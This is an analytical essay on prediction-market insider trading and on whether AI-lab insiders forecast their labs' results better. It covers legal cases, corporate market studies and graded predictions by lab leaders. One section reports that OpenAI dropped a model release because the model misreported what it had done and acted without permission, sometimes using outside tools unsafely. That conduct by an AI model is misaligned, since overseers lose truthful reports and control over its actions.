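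She should start from the price before the purchase, because buying raises the price. If the purchase pushed it from 30 to 40 cents and she applied an L of 4 to the new price, she would count the same evidence twice and arrive at 73%.

The hard part is estimating L. She could find every large bet that a new wallet made at around 30 cents and count how many won. If 63% won, L is about 4, and if 39% won, it is about 1.5. This only works if she includes the losers. If 100 new wallets each made a large bet at 30 cents without inside knowledge, about 30 would win by luck, and each of those would look like an insider's wallet because it was new and had bet heavily on the right answer. Without a count of similar wallets that lost, we can't use the 60 wallets flagged by Unusual Whales to estimate how often such a trade signals a launch.

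The number of wallets can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because all 13 browser wallets won on the same launch. If the launch had an even chance of happening, there was an even chance that all 13 would win. Matt Saincome, the head of Unusual Whales, said that so many new wallets making the same bet at the same time raises the question of "whether the secret is getting out". But a rumour on social media could also produce a cluster like this, by sending a dozen newcomers to Polymarket on the same evening.

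Success across many questions is better evidence. FX News Group's *CFTC charges Google employee with insider trading on Polymarket* reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, alleges that Spagnuolo traded at least 23 contracts "with near-perfect accuracy". If each bet had a 70% chance of winning and they were independent, all 23 would win about once in 3,700 tries. The bets weren't independent, because people compete for places on the same list, but luck is still a much weaker explanation here than for the browser.

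A winning bet that wasn't luck may still have come from skill rather than private information. An outsider who notices a new product's name in the code of a lab's app may open an account, bet heavily just before the launch and win. Foster McCoy's bet on Google relied only on a careful reading of the contract's rules, but his trades might have looked much like those of a Google employee.

According to the allegations in Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), online communities speculated that a Google insider owned Spagnuolo's account, "AlphaRaccoon", and the name then disappeared from the account. This is some evidence that people can spot insiders from trades alone. However, we hear about such guesses when charges follow, and rarely when the trader turns out to be an ordinary gambler.

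The signal will also get worse if many people start copying bets from new wallets, because someone could open several wallets, buy enough to raise the price, and sell to the copiers a few hours later.

### The legal position

The American cases rest on the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and related contracts. Prosecutors accuse Spagnuolo of breaking his duty to Google by using its confidential information to trade. This theory doesn't require trading company shares, so it could also cover an employee who bets on her lab's next model.

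The main dispute is whether such contracts are "swaps" under the Act. According to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026), a swap's underlying event must be "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". On 2 September 2026 Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that bets on search rankings don't qualify, because otherwise a charity raffle or a local table tennis match could involve a financial instrument. They also argued that American law doesn't reach an Italian citizen who lived in Zurich and traded on a platform outside the United States, and that the data had no commercial value to Google. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) notes that Spagnuolo did not outright deny making money from internal information. The court does not appear to have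 ruled on the motion by early December.

Van Dyke's case is further along. He made a similar argument about swaps, and prosecutors replied that the Maduro contracts "are inherently economic", even under the test used by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). For example, someone who held Venezuelan government debt could use the contracts to protect against losses. In late October Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the charges but left the swaps question for trial. She decided that the military's secret plans counted as property under the fraud laws because they were valuable to the military.

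Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 7 December. Prosecutors quoted in The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says* said he planned to argue that trading on confidential information was "common" among military personnel. If that were true, the known cases would be a small part of the total, but a defendant has a reason to claim it.

Prosecutors could probably bring a case over an AI release more easily than over search rankings. A new model can affect rivals' revenue and chip makers' share prices, so its release has a clearer economic consequence than a singer's popularity. A lab could also show more easily that its launch date was valuable. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco could hardly claim, as Spagnuolo does, to have lived outside the country, but could still argue that the platform was foreign, since Polymarket's main exchange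 is officially run from Panama.

Government testers face a separate prohibition. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* explains that the Eddie Murphy Rule bars people with confidential government information from trading on it in futures, options or swaps, and that the CFTC used the rule for the first time against Van Dyke. It would presumably apply to an American official who had tested an unreleased model, if contracts on the model's release count as swaps.

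### Do insiders make prices more accurate?

The economist Robin Hanson, who helped develop prediction markets, has long defended insider trading on them because it brings private information into the price. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has made the same case. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes him praising the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

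The opposing argument is that outsiders will leave a market where they keep losing to people who know the answer. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening and a professional trader offers to buy and sell contracts on it. One in ten of her customers knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the event is coming, 55% of customers will buy (the 10% who know, plus half of the other 90%). If it isn't, 45% will. A purchase therefore raises her estimate to 55%, and she has to charge at least 55 cents to avoid losing money. By the same reasoning, she can pay at most 45 cents when a customer sells.

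If three in ten customers know the outcome, her prices become 65 and 35 cents. An outsider who estimates the chance at 60% from research would buy at 55 cents but not at 65, so that research never affects the price in the second market.

But the price in the second market also reflects what informed customers know sooner. Once purchases outnumber sales by five, the professional's estimate would be 73% with one informed customer in ten and 96% with three in ten. Hanson's side and the other side are therefore describing two effects of having a larger share of informed customers.

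Whether insider bets help or harm a market's accuracy depends on the question. A few people at a lab may know a release date, and outsiders' research adds little to what they know, so insider bets probably improve the price on that question. No single lab's staff know which company will lead a ranking in December, so insider bets would do more damage there if they drove away the outsiders who compare all the companies.

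A television contest filmed before it airs is roughly comparable to a finished but unreleased AI model. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that bettors on Kalshi predicted the latest winner of *Survivor* with remarkable accuracy. The programme airs months after filming, so people who knew the result had plenty of time to trade. Nobody has shown that they did, but if they did, the public could get accurate information from the price before the broadcast.

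Insider betting also raises problems unrelated to accuracy. An employee who has bet against a release by June has a reason to delay it, and insider bets may reveal plans that a lab wants to keep from its rivals. Exchanges also want to partner with companies, which have little reason to support a market that pays their staff to leak.

### Stricter rules in 2026

Both large exchanges became stricter in 2026. In February, Kalshi banned a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast and a former candidate for governor of California over alleged insider trading. In March, it began to block politicians and athletes from some markets in advance. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and told ABC News that it had exceeded that number in the first three months of 2026. The increase could be due to more insider trading, closer monitoring or just more customers.

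Coplan had earlier welcomed people with an edge, but in late March Polymarket published new rules that prohibit trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips. The rules also prohibit betting by anyone who can influence the outcome. On 31 March the CFTC's enforcement director called it a "myth" that insider trading law does not apply to prediction markets.

Intelligize reports that the gun maker Smith & Wesson prohibits its staff from taking any position connected with the company. OpenAI prohibits only trades in which inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage. Smith & Wesson's rule is easier to enforce because an investigator needs to know only who placed the bet. Under OpenAI's rule, the investigator also has to establish what the employee knew at the time.

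Anthropic has considered requiring staff to sell its shares on preset schedules after it goes public. Intelligize points out that this would not stop an employee from betting on a model's release date.

Finding lab employees among traders may be harder than finding campaign workers. Kalshi checks customers' names against public lists of paid campaign staff, but AI labs publish no such lists, so Kalshi would have to rely on sources such as social media and employment records. Even a full staff list might not narrow the search much. Google says the tool Spagnuolo used was available to all its employees, in which case any of them could have seen the same data.

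## Do insiders forecast their own lab's results better?

Insiders' bets mostly become public when they win, so they can't show how well insiders forecast in general. No published study has been found that compares AI lab insiders with outsiders on the same questions. The nearest controlled evidence comes from prediction markets that other companies ran for their own employees. Those employees beat the experts' forecasts, although Google's employees were much too optimistic about deadlines. Lab leaders' public predictions are weaker evidence, because few can be graded and the labs supply much of the data.

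### What a fair test would need

A fair test would put the same questions to a lab's staff and to outsiders on the same day, keep the answers sealed until the questions resolved, and score both groups the same way. It should also include questions about rival labs. OpenAI's researchers may forecast OpenAI's results better than outsiders do simply because they understand AI better. When they forecast Google's results, they have that expertise without inside access, so comparing their scores on the two labs helps show how much inside access improves their forecasts.

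Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders have an average Brier score of 0.20 on questions about both Google and OpenAI, while OpenAI's staff score 0.17 on Google and 0.12 on OpenAI. Expertise then explains an improvement of 0.03, and inside access a further 0.05. Luck could easily hide a difference of that size. If the gap between two groups' scores has a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.05 requires about 200 independent questions.

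Labs have good reasons not to take part. If forty employees put the chance of a release by June at 95%, anyone who saw their answers would know the plan. Staff can also influence when a model comes out, so a good score on release dates would partly reflect that influence, not just forecasting skill.

Existing panels don't show whether insiders forecast their own lab's results better. The Forecasting Research Institute's headline medians combine people in the AI industry with the other experts on its panel. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) treats employees of AI companies as a separate group, alongside economists, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. But its questions were about the American economy, and the groups' medians were similar, with annual growth of about 2.5%. Working at an AI company apparently doesn't lead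 people to a very different view of the economy, though it may still help them predict their employer's next model.

### Prediction markets inside companies

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and a producer of basic materials. Google opened its markets to all employees from 2005 to 2007, and 1,465 of them traded. Many questions asked whether the company would meet a quarterly goal, such as finishing a product on time or reaching a number of Gmail users. Traders used play money, which Google turned into raffle tickets for $10,000 in prizes each quarter. Ford let staff with relevant expertise predict its weekly vehicle sales. The third firm invited 58 hand-picked employees to predict economic figures and political events.

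The researchers compared each market's forecasts with an expert's forecasts from about the same time. Ford had official sales forecasts, which most of the traders could not see. At the other two companies, experts had set the ranges or thresholds that people bet on, trying to make each outcome equally likely, so the researchers could infer what the experts expected.

| Company | Expert forecast | Reduction in mean squared error | Reduction in typical error | p-value |
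|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Official forecast of weekly sales | 26% | 14% | 0.104 |
| Google | Ranges for demand | 27% | 15% | 0.00004 |
| Third firm | Ranges for economic figures | 8% | 4% | 0.002 |
| Third firm | Single thresholds for economic figures | 9% | 5% | 0.002 |

The markets won every comparison, reducing squared error by up to 25% in the published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015). Ford's result is the most relevant because the company took its official forecasts very seriously, but the result covers only 13 weeks and could be due to luck.

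Everyone on both sides worked for the company, so the study shows that many insiders together can beat one well-placed insider, not that insiders beat outsiders. The result is a reason to doubt that a chief executive's prediction is the best forecast the company could produce. A Google executive, who joked about being shocked by the "lack of brown-nosing", once told staff that the company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior person for an important project, and that the internal market had forecast this.

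Google's traders were too optimistic mainly about whether projects would finish on time. Judging by the equation fitted to 38 such markets, a 50-cent contract on a project finishing on time was worth only about 25 cents. Traders showed no significant optimism about product quality or demand, and they were too pessimistic about outside news. Model release dates are much like project deadlines, so lab staff may well expect their own releases too early. But the bias at Google faded over the two and a half years, as traders gained experience and the less successful ones left.

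People who worked on a project had no measurable advantage in betting on it, but software engineers across the company earned higher returns than other staff. Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe project members as optimistic, but their results show statistically significant optimism only among the members' friends.

Employees' moods also affected prices. When Google's share price rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes cost three or four cents more than usual. An earlier analysis, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that new employees leaned optimistic and that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar trades. If the same is true at AI labs, confident forecasts from ten engineers who sit together are much weaker evidence than ten independent forecasts.

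Ford also ran markets on whether focus groups would like new car features. The contracts cost about 11 cents more on average than they turned out to be worth, and features with mixed support among employees seem never to have won enough interest from the focus groups. Insiders may be similarly overoptimistic on questions settled by Chatbot Arena results, because a lab's staff know their model but have to guess what strangers will vote for.

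None of this evidence covers the secrets a lab would guard most closely. Google ran no markets on its most confidential projects or on the goals that mattered most to its share price. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four cases at other companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* calls the record of corporate markets mixed.

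### Lab leaders' predictions, graded

Grading the predictions fairly requires a rule for choosing them, because critics remember the ones that failed and companies remember the ones that came true. Here a prediction counts if the head of a lab said publicly, since the start of 2025, what AI would be doing by a stated time, and that time has passed. The table covers four widely reported predictions that meet the rule, though there are probably others that attracted less attention.

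| Prediction | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, doubtful for Anthropic |
| AI may write essentially all code (Amodei) | March 2025 | March 2026 | Unproven for the industry, nearly true at Anthropic by one employee's account |
| AI may do half the development on one project (Zuckerberg) | April 2025 | April 2026 | Too vague to grade |
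| OpenAI has an automated research intern (Altman) | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own measure |

Amodei made his predictions at the Council on Foreign Relations. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported the 90% figure that week as a claim about all code. Six months later, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded that the industry was nowhere near 90%. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave the prediction an F when The Information asked about it.

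A more generous reading limits the claim to Anthropic's code. About seven months after the prediction, Redwood Research doubted that this version was true either, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* In January 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote on X that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). His post isn't a measurement, so it can't settle when, or whether, Anthropic passed 90%.

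The answer also depends on what we count. In a forum thread called *Dario Amodei*, one commenter marked the prediction false because the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Another replied that lines are a natural way to read "amount of code". By that measure, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) suggests that the 90% figure might well be true of the whole industry by March 2026, although the blogger had put the prediction in his calendar a year earlier expecting to laugh at it. If that impression is right, the insider's forecast was too early, but this outsider had been too sceptical.

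Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hedged his prediction so much that hardly any outcome could prove him wrong. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes him using both "probably" and "maybe" in one sentence. Grading the prediction would also require Meta's records and a definition of what counts as half the development.

OpenAI's goal had a clear date, but no independent party judged whether the company met it. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built its automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the target, defined it and graded the result itself. eWeek's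 *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work the company hands to its agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

eWeek reports that people still decide what needs to be done, while the agents take on limited pieces of the work. That fits a definition that allows human direction, but many people who heard the goal in 2025 may have imagined something more independent. We can't tell whether Altman forecast well or OpenAI defined the goal so loosely that it could hardly miss. A test written in October 2025 and run by someone outside OpenAI would have shown which was true.

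### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that, in internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

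OpenAI planned an October release but has not said how likely its staff thought it was. Suppose an employee who had seen the schedule gave it 95%, while an outsider who knew only OpenAI's habits gave it 60%. With no release in October, the employee's Brier score would be 0.90 and the outsider's 0.36.

*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, which gave the outsider a public warning. Inside the company, the researchers who ran the safety tests presumably saw the trouble coming first. An employee who knew the launch date but not the test results could have forecast worse than a careful reader of the news.

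On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Someone who had seen the plan for October would have won a bet on "a new Astra model by the end of November" but lost a bet on GPT-6.1 by name.

### Reasons to exaggerate, and reasons to listen

Lab leaders gain from predicting fast progress in ways that most outsiders don't. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* reports that Altman announced his research goals on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from selling shares to the public. Bold predictions may also attract engineers who want to work at the leading lab. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s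 suspicion that some of the grandest claims have "at least one eye on marketing".

Secrecy can have the opposite effect, because a lab with a strong unreleased result may say nothing to avoid alerting its rivals. The predictions we hear are then a poor sample of what its leaders believe. Leaders also make statements that don't help sales. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, on the weekend when OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for the industry to slow down. Mandatory safety rules would burden OpenAI too, so calling for them would be an odd way to advertise, even if a warning about a powerful product also promotes it.

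Leaders can also make their predictions come true by moving staff and computing power to the task, which makes them more accurate about their own goals but not about AI in general. But Google advised its staff to set targets that they would meet about 65% of the time. If AI labs do the same, an outsider should give an announced goal a probability closer to 65% than 95%.

The best argument for listening to insiders is that they see the evidence first. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected over the previous three years. He was judging his own expectations, but Todd's comparison of forecasts, described earlier, gives him some support. In that comparison, lab leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups had been too pessimistic. Lab leaders' incentive to exaggerate does little harm to their accuracy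 when most other forecasters guess too low.

### Does the advantage fade with time?

A simple model suggests that a head start is worth much less in long forecasts. Suppose an insider sees a lab's results 1.5 months before the public does, which is about the lead that recent models suggest. When she forecasts h months ahead, h months of surprises can upset her forecast. The outsider's information is older, so he is exposed to h + 1.5 months of them. If errors grow with the square root of time, her typical error is

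√(h / (h + 1.5))

times his. That makes it 37% smaller at one month, 11% smaller at six months and only 3% smaller at two years.

Insiders see results earlier, but optimism can cancel this advantage. Suppose surprises typically move a benchmark score by 2 points in a month, and an insider expects the score to rise half a point a month too fast. Her expected squared error for a forecast h months ahead is 4h + (0.5h)². An unbiased outsider whose information is 1.5 months older has an expected squared error of 4(h + 1.5), so the insider is more accurate only for forecasts less than 4.9 months ahead. Real outsiders have biases too, and if they expect too little progress, the insider's advantage may last longer. Some inside knowledge also stays useful for longer than a test score. For example, a lab that has ordered next year's chips has a good idea of how large its next training run can be.

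The evidence on this is limited. In Google's markets, traders showed almost no optimism in the first few trades on a question, but by the second hundred trades it had grown to about 16 cents per contract. We might have expected traders to become more realistic as deadlines approached. Only the most popular questions drew that many trades, and those questions may have differed from the rest. The markets also ran on quarterly goals, so they don't show how well insiders forecast several years ahead.

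Insiders and outsiders disagree most about longer-range forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts predicted far less progress than lab leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence imply. The insiders' dates have not yet passed, so neither side has been proved right. OpenAI's target for a fully automated researcher is March 2028. According to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI matching Nobel laureates across many fields could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, which would mean by January 2027.
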